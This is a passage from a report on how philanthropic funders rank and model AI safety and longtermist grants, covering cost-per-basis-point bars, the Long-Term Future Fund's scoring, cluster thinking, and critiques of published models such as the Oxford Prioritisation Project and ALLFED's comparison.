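Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, placing one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They based the ranking on both rough impact estimates and grantmakers' intuitions, then divided the list into tiers. After working out how much the funder could afford to spend each year, they decided to fund new grants that were at least as good as those in tier 4, and some that were only as good as those in tier 5. About 40% of the money granted in those 18 months went to grants that would have met the tier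 4 standard, and about 70% went to grants that would have met the tier 5 standard.

To apply this bar, grantmakers have to know some of the weaker tier 4 grants and judge whether a new proposal is at least as good value for money. Unlike the health bar of 2,000, this bar has no figure, so outsiders cannot apply it themselves.

Karnofsky accepted that the ideal method would be to estimate each grant's value per dollar, perhaps using the reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to depart from his more informal conclusions. He did not consider the approach hopeless, but thought it would take far more work to affect the funder's decisions, and that staff could better spend the time finding and evaluating grants.

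Later documents give only hints. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving promised to evaluate applications "holistically". It listed cost-effectiveness as a criterion but defined this as having a reasonable and well-justified budget. In the first round, reviewers concentrated on the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and strategy for reducing risk.

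The AI teams have some kind of bar for returns. In a discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post, a staff member explained why good organisations might still have funding gaps. One reason was that the organisations could put more money to good use, but "not above our ROI [return on investment] bar". The staff member did not say in the comment where the bar was or how staff estimated the return.

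Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a funder under pressure to make grants faster. It expected to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. It had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Staff can easily build a rough model in that time, but fewer people may question its inputs when only one other person has to approve the grant.

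In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger gave a reason to worry less about close calls. Many of the funder's best grants were far above the bar, but only after staff had recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation. A more precise model would not have changed the decision to fund them, and staff could not have modelled an organisation that nobody had yet proposed. Berger still sees an advantage in simply funding whatever clears the bar, because it keeps a funder open to good proposals that don't fit its own strategy.

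### Can a model overrule judgement?

Unlike a rule of that kind, the middle view may not allow an estimate to change a grantmaker's mind. Suppose staff doubt the applicant for the invented grant, although it passes the bar at $16.7 million per basis point. If their policy is to consider the model alongside other factors, they can reject the grant because of their doubts or approve it because of the estimate. They would have the same choice if they liked the applicant and the grant failed the bar. Unless the policy sets how much weight the estimate gets, no result can force them to reconsider.

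Judgement also affects the estimate itself. If staff think adoption would remove an average of 15 microdooms instead of 40, the grant would cost about $44 million per basis point and miss the bar. A grantmaker who likes the project could then raise the chance of success from 20% to 25%, the chance of adoption from 25% to 30%, and the counterfactual share from 30% to 36%. Few colleagues would object to any one of these changes, but together they bring the cost down to $24.7 million, just inside the bar. The grantmaker might also cite the applicant's track record as a further argument for the grant, even though that record was already the reason for raising the chance of success.

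One way to prevent this is to use judgement in setting the bar. Open Philanthropy generally wants organisations that raise money for effective charities to bring in at least $2 for every $1 they spend. It calls the exact level subjective, but chose a high one partly because it thinks its models are too favourable to such organisations. One of them had raised about $800,000 on expenses of about $300,000. Staff deducted 15% for donors who already knew about effective giving, which left a ratio of 2.27. A 26% deduction would have put the organisation below the bar. Because staff had expressed their scepticism as a number, a low enough estimate could still have counted against an organisation they admired.

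GiveWell has come closer to saying how much its models count, though its position has varied. An older GiveWell page gives the estimates "only limited" weight. More recently its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said they made up "80% plus" of the case for its malaria and deworming programmes. Isabel Arjmand, in *How we work 1*, explains that GiveWell may fund a grant slightly below its threshold if it is especially strong in other ways, and may turn down one slightly above. Under this policy, judgement can change the decision only when the estimate is close to the threshold.

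Arjmand's example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. If GiveWell assessed six states and only four met its threshold, it would in theory fund only those four. The charity would be the same in all six, so staff opinion of its leadership could not explain the difference.

A policy like this would leave much more to judgement in AI safety. GiveWell has historically treated differences of two to three times or more as significant. If a funder with a bar of $25 million per basis point let staff overrule any estimate within a factor of three of the bar, they would use judgement to decide every grant estimated at between about $8 million and $75 million per basis point. The invented grant falls well inside that range. Its estimate also depends so heavily on the figure for risk removed that even a result outside the range might not be convincing. The model would still help staff to reject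 very weak proposals and to see which assumptions a grant depended on, but they would decide most plausible grants much as they would without it.

There is a reasonable case against giving every model the same weight, because an estimate based on several good trials deserves more trust than one based on guesses. Salisbury also argues that considering several perspectives, without always converting them to the same units, makes decisions more robust, though he admits GiveWell has no settled way to do this consistently. But a funder could choose a different weight for each model according to its evidence, as long as staff set it before they saw the result.

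Published examples are little evidence of how often models change decisions. Open Philanthropy's four 2025 examples all came from grants it had made, and all cleared the relevant bar. A funder could find out by asking staff to record a provisional decision before they build each model. If many estimates contradicted those decisions but staff never changed a decision, the models would not be affecting which grants they approved.

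## The case for relying on grantmakers' judgement

Some funders choose small speculative grants with little or no modelling and rely on people who know the field to judge each project and applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way until it closed in August 2026, and it published detailed accounts of how it made decisions.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) says that one fund manager investigated each application, assessed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold.

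The threshold depended largely on how much money the fund had. The table shows how much it expected to spend in six months at each level, given the applications it was receiving in 2023.

| Period | Threshold | Six-month spending at this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | About $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | About $5 million |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million |

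Suppose an investigator scored the invented AI safety grant at 4, and two colleagues scored it at 2 and 2.5. The average is 2.83, so the fund would have approved the grant in July 2023 and rejected it in August, although nothing about the project had changed.

Managers generally used the scores to express how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, so the scores did not measure value per dollar. Managers also scored clear cases less precisely. Such scores are enough for accepting or rejecting an application, but Stein-Perlman wants grantmakers to look for projects ten times better than the bar, and the scores are a poor way to find them. Old scores are also hard to reuse when the budget changes, because an application that was clearly good enough when the threshold was 2.0 may be a close call at 2.9.

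In the fund's description of a typical borderline application, a student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for a stipend of 6 to 12 months to work on an idea that excites a well-known mentor but not the fund's managers. More evidence of dedication or unusual talent would help the applicant, and signs of dishonesty would hurt. A modeller could use such evidence to adjust the estimated chance of success, but most of the work would still be judging the person.

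Managers did some arithmetic. One guessed that they made explicit calculations for 5–20% of grants. Another had modelled whole classes of grant, such as stipends for independent researchers, and mostly applied rough rules to individual applications. A third compared each application with an imagined grant that was only just worth making. If that grant cost $40,000, the invented $100,000 grant would cost 2.5 times as much, so the manager would ask whether two grants like it were better than five of the $40,000 grants. This comparison requires a judgement of relative value rather than an estimate in microdooms. The manager could write that judgement down, and a colleague could challenge it.

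### The fund's closure and its successors

The Long-Term Future Fund's public accounts of its grantmaking stayed qualitative. In November 2024 it published fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, ranging from $6,000 to $175,000. Each entry described the project and the applicant's record, but none estimated the grant's value. The next month the fund argued for its own funding by pointing to gaps that other funders left. It acknowledged that a complete argument would need more, such as cost-effectiveness analyses or direct comparisons with other opportunities.

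Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". The fund had deliberately relied on grantmakers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. Parikh thought full-time grantmakers had too little contact with such work to understand it deeply, and so found it hard to back promising ideas that others overlooked.

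A new team can inherit its predecessors' written estimates but not their judgement. Parikh gave this as the main reason for closing the fund instead of passing on its name. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, drew the same conclusion in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, where it said it could not rely on its evaluation of the old fund when deciding whether to rely on the Transformative AI Fund. Unlike its predecessor, the new fund has a full-time team, and EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact.

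The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which some of the same managers run, still uses the old scoring system. Its *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale from -5 to +5, with a threshold "likely" between 2.5 and 3.

About $2 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 that planned to distribute $15–25 million in its first round. Evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them and say at what point the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Donors then choose which evaluators to follow. The platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, suggests that a donor who knows none of the evaluators spend about 10 hours choosing among them, compared with about 50 hours choosing projects directly. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, whether or not the projects succeed, so the main check on them is whether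 donors follow them again.

Even the S-Process, the method behind Lightcone Commons, uses numbers. According to a comment on the platform's announcement, an evaluator draws up a function giving the value of each additional dollar to a project and writes a note about it. The evaluator has to say how projects compare, but not how much existential risk any of them would remove.

### Why a small grant may not justify a model

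One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave several reasons for not analysing grants as GiveWell does, including the size of the fund's grants. Its average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million. If GiveWell spent 1,000 hours on a grant of that size, the fund would spend eight hours on its average grant at the same ratio of time to money.

The fund also had to consider many applications it would never support. Its former chair recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, and funded 263 of those 878. Spending two hours modelling each of the 878 would have taken about 1,750 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, and the fund relied largely on part-time managers.

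This is a good argument against long models but is weaker against short ones. The seven-line model of the invented grant takes minutes to write once someone has the inputs. At least one manager had also found that one model of a common type of grant can be used for dozens of applications.

The manager also cited the lack of randomised trials, but this counts against judgement too. Experience can improve a grantmaker's sense of who will finish a project without improving their sense of how much the project matters.

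People also often disagree about whether a project would help or do harm. A one-in-ten chance of adding 200 microdooms was enough to put the invented grant below its bar, so a modeller who can't estimate that chance can't tell whether to make the grant.

Judgement doesn't remove this uncertainty, but a funder can handle it with a separate rule. The ARM Fund tries to reject any grant with a high enough chance of serious harm, and worries most about work that could speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe.

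The last reason is that the fund saw itself as providing seed money, and hoped larger funders would take over if a project proved worth expanding. A first grant of $40,000 is partly a way to find out whether the project deserves more, and a mistake costs little if the project simply fails. A detailed estimate of the final benefit is therefore less urgent for the seed funder, but someone still has to judge that benefit before committing millions.

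### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, makes a broader argument in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He distinguishes two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, someone breaks the question into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. The basic formula for a grant is an example. In cluster thinking, someone looks at the question from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits how much any uncertain one can influence the decision.

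Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might improve the odds of humans eventually colonising space. A sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert scepticism and another 95% for the weaker record of such charities. She halves the vaccine estimate twice. This leaves 25% of the vaccine estimate and 0.0125% of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is easy to reach when the benefit includes every future inhabitant of other planets.

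A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour but chooses the vaccines, because the better-supported considerations favour them. She gives a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good. The weight depends on robustness, by which Karnofsky means roughly how likely a conclusion is to survive more information and thought.

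Karnofsky argues for cluster thinking partly because a single missing step can ruin a long calculation. Suppose the modeller of the invented grant never asked whether the technique would still work on the AI systems that exist when the danger arises. If there is a one in ten chance that it would, the true cost is $167 million per basis point instead of $16.7 million. An experienced researcher who has seen many techniques become obsolete may distrust the project without identifying the missing step. Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasters tend to combine several models, and that if one part of such a system gave an answer ten billion times larger than the rest, the most likely explanation would be a coding error.

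Cluster thinking still gives calculations some weight, so it supports the middle view at least as much as it supports doing without models. It favours nearly unaided judgement only when the calculation is so fragile that it should get almost no weight. That may well be true of an estimate of microdooms, but it isn't true of an estimate of whether a team will finish its research.

The objection that judgement also leads to errors, and that these are harder to spot, is strongest here, and Karnofsky concedes much of it. He finds it very hard to explain which outside perspectives he is using and how he weighs them, while a written chain of reasoning is easier to discuss and correct. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking because it helps people find ideas that those with conventional views would reject. He at first resisted other people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic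 risks because he took them for naive logic, but he later came to regard those views as extremely important. Someone who gives a lot of weight to what seems normal may miss ideas like these.

Karnofsky answers that calculations also rest on intuition when most of their inputs are guesses, and that a modeller can often reach whatever conclusion they like. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model removes bias, but it doesn't make a grantmaker's weighting any easier for a colleague to inspect.

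### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky argued that philanthropy may be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failing if its expected value was high enough, though he thought that value was often impossible to quantify. His examples of successes include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

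A funder could accept all this and still model every grant. Stein-Perlman also looks for rare, outstanding projects, and uses models to find them. Karnofsky's case for judgement also depends on the claim that the best opportunities are hard to justify to outsiders, because the reasons for them are complex and spread across years of conversations and reading. He feared that staff who had to defend each grant in public would avoid those that were hard to explain. At Open Philanthropy, these staff therefore wrote for internal decision-makers, and other staff prepared the public account later.

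Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, and hoped eventually to defer to whoever knew most about a cause. The Long-Term Future Fund's practice of averaging scores works against this. A grant with scores of 5, 2 and 1 averages 2.67, so it would have missed a threshold of 2.9 despite one manager's enthusiasm, while a grant with three mild scores of 3 would have passed. Lightcone Commons is closer to Karnofsky's ideal, because one evaluator can direct money to a project that all the others dislike.

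Famous successes are weak evidence that this approach works, since people remember the bold bets that paid off. Karnofsky acknowledges this possible bias but replies that his examples come from a small group of philanthropists who were already prominent in their fields. That makes luck a less likely explanation, though it leaves the number of failures unknown.

Another danger is that a funder's trusted experts are its friends. Karnofsky wrote that he lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and that excluding friends' advice would mean losing some of the opinions he valued most. He asked staff to disclose such ties and look for opposing views, but accepted that backing unpopular ideas carried a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed. A model would give a sceptical colleague specific inputs to question, though a grantmaker could still favour a friend by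 raising those inputs.

The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still favours deferring to specialists and doesn't require consensus, but the funder has added more checks. Staff now forecast a grant's odds of success, track those forecasts, and use a minimum expected return to settle uncertain decisions. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

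### Hazy probabilities and wrong-way reductions

In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith, who ran much of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness work, argues against the advice to assign a probability to every uncertainty. He considers it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a tidy method that needs something people don't have. Smith thinks it fails in the same way as the advice to settle every question about how to live by consulting the Bible, which contains clear guidance on whom to worship but very little on whether to start a business.

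A probability works well for a coin toss because people have seen many coin tosses. Smith calls a number "hazy" when nothing comparable supports it. Asked for the chance that someone will build a working computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime, he imagines himself saying 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and finally compromising on 1 in 1,000. Even the compromise is arbitrary, because if he considered the first two answers equally likely to be right, their average would be about 1 in 200, five times higher. A grant whose value depended on this number could be approved or rejected depending on how he combined the two answers.

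When Smith's essay appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter replied that Bayesian decision theory already distinguishes hazy probabilities from solid ones. In this theory, people express beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, with hazy ones changing more. Suppose one funder gives a project a 20% chance of success because 40 of 200 similar projects succeeded. Another also says 20%, but on a hunch that deserves no more weight than having seen one of five similar projects succeed. If the next ten similar projects all fail, the first funder's estimate falls only to 19%, while the second's falls to about 7%.

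This answers Smith's complaint that the method treats hazy and well-founded probabilities alike. It helps less with a single decision made today, because both funders would enter 20% in the formula and get the same answer. Shrinkage towards a prior, which Karnofsky proposed in 2011, could distinguish the two cases, but Smith thinks the data for it rarely exist.

Another reply is that anyone who has to act needs a probability, whether they admit it or not. Smith quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares saying this, and disagrees. Approving the invented grant implies that its benefit is above some minimum, but a grantmaker can believe that without having a particular figure in mind. Soares's point is a good answer to a grantmaker who claims to assume nothing about the size of the benefit, but it doesn't show that writing "40" would improve the decision.

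Smith offers no formula to replace the one he criticises. He suggests looking for grants that seem good under several different models, asking experts who think differently, and funding some projects that will produce observable results soon. He also accepts that informal judgement can be biased and that the options it ranks highest may disappoint. His objection to false precision also applies to a fund that rejects a project for averaging 2.83 when the threshold is 2.9, because the fund is treating a vague impression as an exact number.

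## Published models of particular grants and organisations

Very few public models estimate the value of a single AI safety grant. Most estimate the value of a whole organisation or compare one field with another, and some of the people who built them came to distrust the results.

### The Oxford Prioritisation Project

Between January and May 2017, a group of volunteers in Oxford researched where to give £10,000 so that it would do the most good. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* (2017), the group's director and secretary, Sittler and Jacob L, explain that they had wanted the whole team to draw up a shortlist in a principled way. But four of the nine members dropped out, so the two of them chose the shortlist themselves, based partly on hunches about impact and partly on which organisations would be most instructive to model.

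The team ended up with four organisations. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does technical research on AI risk, Animal Charity Evaluators recommends animal charities, and StrongMinds treats depression in Africa. The team built a model of each and measured the results in human-equivalent well-being-adjusted life years (HEWALYs).

To estimate how much research a donation to MIRI buys, the team put the cost of a researcher's whole career at $1 million to $3 million, with an average of $1.8 million, according to a forum discussion called *Quant model for ai safety donations*. At that average, $10,000 buys about 1/180 of a career. The team also had to estimate how far that research would lower the risk of extinction and how much extinction would destroy. It assumed that the future contains about 10^17 person-years and estimated 2,053,690,000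 HEWALYs per $10,000 for MIRI.

Nearly all of that number comes from the assumed size of the future. Dividing it by 10^17 gives about 0.02 microdooms per $10,000, if one person-year counts as one HEWALY and we ignore the spread in the inputs. MIRI's cost is then roughly $49 million per basis point, nearly three times that of the invented AI safety grant and about twice its funder's bar. By this measure, MIRI looks like an expensive way to reduce risk, despite its very high estimate in HEWALYs.

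One commenter on the team's post *Expected value estimates we cautiously took literally* could find no justification for the figure of 10^17 and asked what would happen if the true figure were 10^11 or 10^50. The estimate is proportional to this input, so 10^11 would reduce it to about 2,000 HEWALYs and 10^50 would raise it to about 2 × 10^42.

The team shrank each estimate towards a prior for how much good $10,000 can do. MIRI's estimate was so uncertain that the prior almost completely outweighed it, and the figure fell by a factor of about 11 million, to 180.8 HEWALYs. 80,000 Hours, with an adjusted estimate of about 1,038 HEWALYs, received the £10,000.

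A slightly wider prior would have sent the money to MIRI instead. According to the same discussion, MIRI overtakes 80,000 Hours once the prior's scale parameter, which sets its width, rises above about 1.09. For a lognormal prior, a scale of 1.09 means a 90% chance that an organisation's value lies within a factor of six of the median, so a donor who expected organisations to differ by more than that would have chosen MIRI. The team member who built the MIRI model saw no principled way to choose the width.

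A reader of the team's post *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision* made a related objection. The reader argued that someone who has only considered mosquito-net charities, and then learns how much might be at stake in human extinction, should conclude that they have been looking in the wrong place. In this model, the discovery changed almost nothing. The objection is good if the prior reflects only charities that could never have affected extinction. But if the prior were wide enough for every enormous claim to be accepted, the money would go to whoever made the largest claim.

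Building the model helped persuade the MIRI modeller that AI safety was important, but they would not rely on a model like it to decide whether to donate to MIRI, and would give much more weight to qualitative evidence. They also doubted that improving such models was worth much more effort when the same time could go into gathering information.

The critic of the 10^17 figure also pointed out problems with the winning estimate. The team had valued 80,000 Hours only for the new donations it brought to Giving What We Can, using 80,000 Hours' own numbers. The estimate left out people whom 80,000 Hours had moved into or away from particular causes, although the organisation's main work is changing people's careers.

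Sittler and Jacob L rated the method more highly than the MIRI modeller did. They call their team's models "extremely speculative" but still regard them as the project's most useful research. The team built them only in the last few weeks. Less experienced members made more progress once they had a model to work on, and arguments went better when people had to say which input they would change. Jacob L thought one six-hour session on the final inputs might have achieved as much as the first few weeks of the project. They advise similar groups to start modelling on the first day.

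These benefited the discussion, but the directors offer no evidence that they led to a better donation. The two also spent about 800 hours between them allocating £10,000. A reader calculated that they could have earned about £6,000 at the minimum wage in that time and donated that too. A team member replied that the choice of recipient could matter far more than the extra money, because the models' estimates for the four organisations differed by a factor of about 100. This reply holds only if the organisations themselves differ as much as the estimates do.

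### Evaluations that stopped short of an estimate

Unlike the Oxford team, Sempere never reached a common unit of impact in his 2021 evaluations of longtermist organisations. He could count little beyond staff, money and publications.

Sempere's entry on the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations covers a group that tries to make British politicians care more about the long term. The group had spent roughly $40,000 in 2020, on one full-time employee. It had recruited 75 parliamentarians and, by its own account, had not yet changed government policy. Sempere considered it very cheap and its work promising. To meet the hypothetical funder's bar of $25 million per basis point, the $40,000 would have to remove 0.16 microdooms of risk. The entry counts the parliamentarians recruited, but a donor cannot tell from it whether their sympathy would reduce risk by that much.

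Some of the numbers he did produce were opinions. He sorted the researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk into about 5 whose work he thought valuable or in line with his priorities, 4 he was unsure about and 14 he considered "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". A modeller could use these figures to assume that 22% of the researchers do useful work, and anyone who later saw that percentage in a spreadsheet might mistake it for an objective count.

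Sempere also read the testimony that staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had given to Congress. He found it thoughtful but couldn't tell whether it had influenced anyone, so he was tempted to defer to Open Philanthropy, which had committed $55 million to the think tank in 2019 and another $8 million in early 2021. Deferring is reasonable for a donor with little time, but an evaluation based on a funder's judgement can't be used to check that judgement.

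Sempere sometimes lacked even basic facts. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had not published its budget or answered his questions about its spending and staff. Without knowing its costs, he could not have calculated its value per dollar even if he had been sure of its value. He warned readers against using any of the evaluations for real decisions as they stood.

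### Resilient foods against AI safety

For ALLFED's model, its director, David Denkenberger, and several colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation to compare spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety. Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce in large quantities if, for example, smoke from a nuclear war blocked out the sun.

To value resilient foods, a modeller needs the chance of such a catastrophe, the damage it would do to humanity's long-term prospects, and the share of that damage that preparation would prevent. For AI safety, Denkenberger and his colleagues assumed that the field would spend $3 billion in total and estimated the value of the last dollar spent. At that point, removing one microdoom costs about $2.5 million at the median, or $250 million per basis point. The invented AI safety grant costs about one-fifteenth as much per microdoom. A funder that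 believed it could still find grants like that one would therefore need to compare resilient foods with the lower cost.

The main output was the share of simulation runs in which resilient foods did better per dollar. That share was about 95% for the next dollar spent and about 60% for the hundred-millionth, by which time the best opportunities would be gone. In a version of the model by Anders Sandberg, one of Denkenberger's collaborators, the shares were about 100% and 80%.

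Even if these percentages are right, they do not show which field has the higher expected value. Suppose one project is certain to remove 1 microdoom, while another at the same price has a 5% chance of removing 40. The safe project removes more risk in 95% of runs, but the other removes twice as much on average. A funder therefore needs the average effect per dollar as well as these percentages.

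ALLFED cited the model in its 2020 report on its achievements, which said its work offered "the highest expected value at the margin" for improving the long-term future. Sempere put his own inputs into the same model. The 95% fell to about 50%, and the 60% fell to 15%, though he thought 15% was probably too low. He disagreed strongly with several inputs, including the chance of cost overruns and how much ALLFED's work would help in a real disaster. He distrusted the 95% because of the gap between the results, but he also thought the case for this kind of work was more robust than one might have expected, because even a sceptic's inputs gave 50%.

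An estimate from outside ALLFED also fits Sempere's even odds much better than it fits 95%. Marie Buhl, at the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that a hypothetical pilot programme for resilient foods would cost roughly $260 million per basis point, almost the same as the $250 million for AI safety in Denkenberger's comparison. This is weak support, however, because Buhl's 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

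An organisation can overrate itself without anyone acting in bad faith. People who think resilient foods are a poor use of money are unlikely to work on them, so the staff who choose the model's inputs mostly already believe in the project. They also know the most about how quickly a factory could switch to making food, so a funder can't simply ignore them. The funder could ask them for those technical inputs and get the rest, such as the chance of a nuclear war, from people with no stake in the answer.

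Publishing the model made ALLFED's optimism easier to correct. Sempere could change individual inputs and see how the 95% figure changed, and he said he appreciated a quantified model that "gives something to disagree about". He could not have tested ALLFED's view this way if it had only said that its work was extremely valuable.

### What funders publish about single grants

Funders mostly explain individual AI safety grants in words. Open Philanthropy published a long account of a $500,000 grant to MIRI because it and others had found MIRI's research hard to assess. The account explains why Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations" about that research, and relies heavily on expert reviews of MIRI's technical papers. The Oxford team's estimate for MIRI was a single number, but a donor could learn much more about the quality of the research from the reviews.

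Manifund, a funding platform, gives chosen experts their own budgets and lets them decide what to support. By mid-2026 these "regrantors" had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, totalling about $2 million, an average of roughly $14,000. It also quotes the opening lines of the regrantors' reasons for backing the eight best-funded projects. These passages include no estimate of how much risk a project would remove, but together they cover most of the other inputs in the basic formula.

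| Input | A regrantor's reason |
|---|---|
| Chance of success | Joel Becker considered the leader of Lyptus Research, a new safety group, highly competent, relying heavily on colleagues' opinions |
| Chance of adoption | Ethan Perez said that Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, had raised new areas of research for him and his collaborators |
| Counterfactual share | Thomas Larsen said that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs forums and a conference venue, could not get money from many of the usual funders |
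| Cost | Gavin Leech could confirm that a filmmaker worked for less than a tenth of the usual production cost |

Perez's reason is unusually good evidence because he is an AI safety researcher who used the work. A modeller could easily turn each of these remarks into a rough number. The regrantors left out the most uncertain input, which is how much risk the work would remove if adopted. They may have had nothing useful to say about it, or nobody may have thought to ask.

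Privacy is one reason funders publish so few calculations. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, with grants totalling $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on them publicly. Its managers thought some people early in their careers did not want a small grant to link them publicly with effective altruism. A few applicants also worried about revealing dangerous information.

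A published model could harm a grantee more than an ordinary report would. If a funder announces that a researcher has a 20% chance of success, a future employer may focus on the 80% chance of failure. Funders can reduce this risk by letting grantees review the material before publication, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI, but this takes time, as does the modelling. Buhl spent 15 to 20 hours on her estimate, including revisions after ALLFED commented on it. That much time is hard to justify for a small grant.

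These reasons don't apply to models of whole classes of grant, like those one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had built. A funder could publish such models without identifying anyone. Outsiders could then see what the funder assumed about a typical six-month research stipend, for example, and say where they disagreed.

### Faults that recur

Several of these models treat related inputs as independent. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* discusses an example from another model. To value an extra researcher, the modeller estimated how many people would be working on AI safety when advanced AI arrived, and how many people the extra researcher would add to that total by then. A commenter pointed out that both numbers depend on when AI arrives, and that each could vary by orders of magnitude. Treating them as independent gave an oddly high chance that one person would avert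 a catastrophe.

Suppose, for example, that AI arrives either soon or late, with equal probability. If it arrives soon, the field has 300 people and the new researcher adds only themselves, which makes it 0.33% larger. If it arrives late, the field has 30,000 people and the researcher has had time to attract nine others, which makes it 0.033% larger. The average increase is 0.18%. A simulation that draws the two inputs independently will sometimes combine ten new people with a field of only 300, which could not happen in either case, so its average is 0.93%, five times too high.

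Ordinary mistakes are also common. Sempere later counted the errors in two of his earlier sets of evaluations. He found two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in a set covering 24 grants, and significant errors in his assessments of at least 3 of 10 forum posts. Few modellers publish such counts, so his work probably looks worse than that of people who have never checked theirs. For a funder that relies on a single model, having a second person look for mistakes may be more useful than making the inputs more detailed.

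Published results can also go out of date while people still cite them. At its expected 2026 rate, Coefficient Giving alone would spend as much on AI safety in three years as Denkenberger's comparison assumed for the whole field in total. If extra funding has diminishing returns, resilient foods now look better by comparison. But if powerful AI arrives sooner and removes the danger of nuclear war, or makes it irrelevant, there are fewer years in which stored knowledge about food could be useful. Using the 95% figure today therefore requires updating both the AI safety and the resilient food sides of the model.

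The choice of which organisations to model can itself bias a comparison. The Oxford team first shortlisted the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. According to *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision*, the team replaced it with Animal Charity Evaluators because the institute's impact was too difficult to understand. One reader called this measurability bias. How hard an organisation is to model is weak evidence of how much good it does, and the team could not tell from its final ranking whether it had dropped the best candidate.

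## Converting research results into existential risk reduced

Supporters and critics of modelling disagree most about how far a research result, once adopted, would lower the probability of catastrophe. Modellers estimate this either bottom-up, by tracing the steps from one project to a safer outcome, or top-down, by estimating what the whole field of AI safety achieves and crediting the project with a share of that.

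### Following one project to the end

The 40 microdooms in the invented grant could come from multiplying three estimates: AI poses a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, 2% of that risk comes from the kind of failure the technique addresses, and the technique would prevent 2% of those failures once developers adopted it. The product is 0.00004, or 40 microdooms.

A more optimistic grantmaker might guess 20%, 5% and 10%, which gives 1,000 microdooms, while a more pessimistic one might guess 5%, 1% and 1%, which gives 5 microdooms. None of these guesses sounds absurd, and few people could explain why a technique would prevent 2% of failures rather than 10%.

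Writing out the chain makes a grantmaker name the failure they have in mind, and it lets a specialist object to one number without rejecting the rest. But the chain leaves out side benefits. A failed project may still train a researcher who does better work later, or save other teams from trying the same thing.

### Giving the project a share of the field's effect

Sempere prefers to start with the field's total effect, because it is large enough for him to have an intuition about. The chance that one researcher is working on the right idea, and that this idea averts a catastrophe, is too small for him to judge intuitively.

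One way to estimate the total risk reduced by existential-risk research is to imagine that the research community and all its past work had vanished. A participant in the discussion of Linchuan Zhang's *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a forum question about funding bars, did this and said they would be at least twice as worried about AI. If the risk is 10% with the field and would be 20% without it, the field has removed 10 percentage points of risk, or 100,000 microdooms. Divided equally among 1,100 people, that is about 91 microdooms each.

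This total already includes the projects that failed or that nobody used, so multiplying by the chances of success and adoption would count those risks twice. The equal share is an average over past work, while a grant pays for extra work. If earlier researchers took the easiest problems, the next one will achieve less than the average.

The method also does little to help a funder choose between two applicants, because it gives every typical project the same value. To prefer one, the funder needs a reason to think it is better than typical, which usually comes from a bottom-up argument.

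### A career model in microdooms

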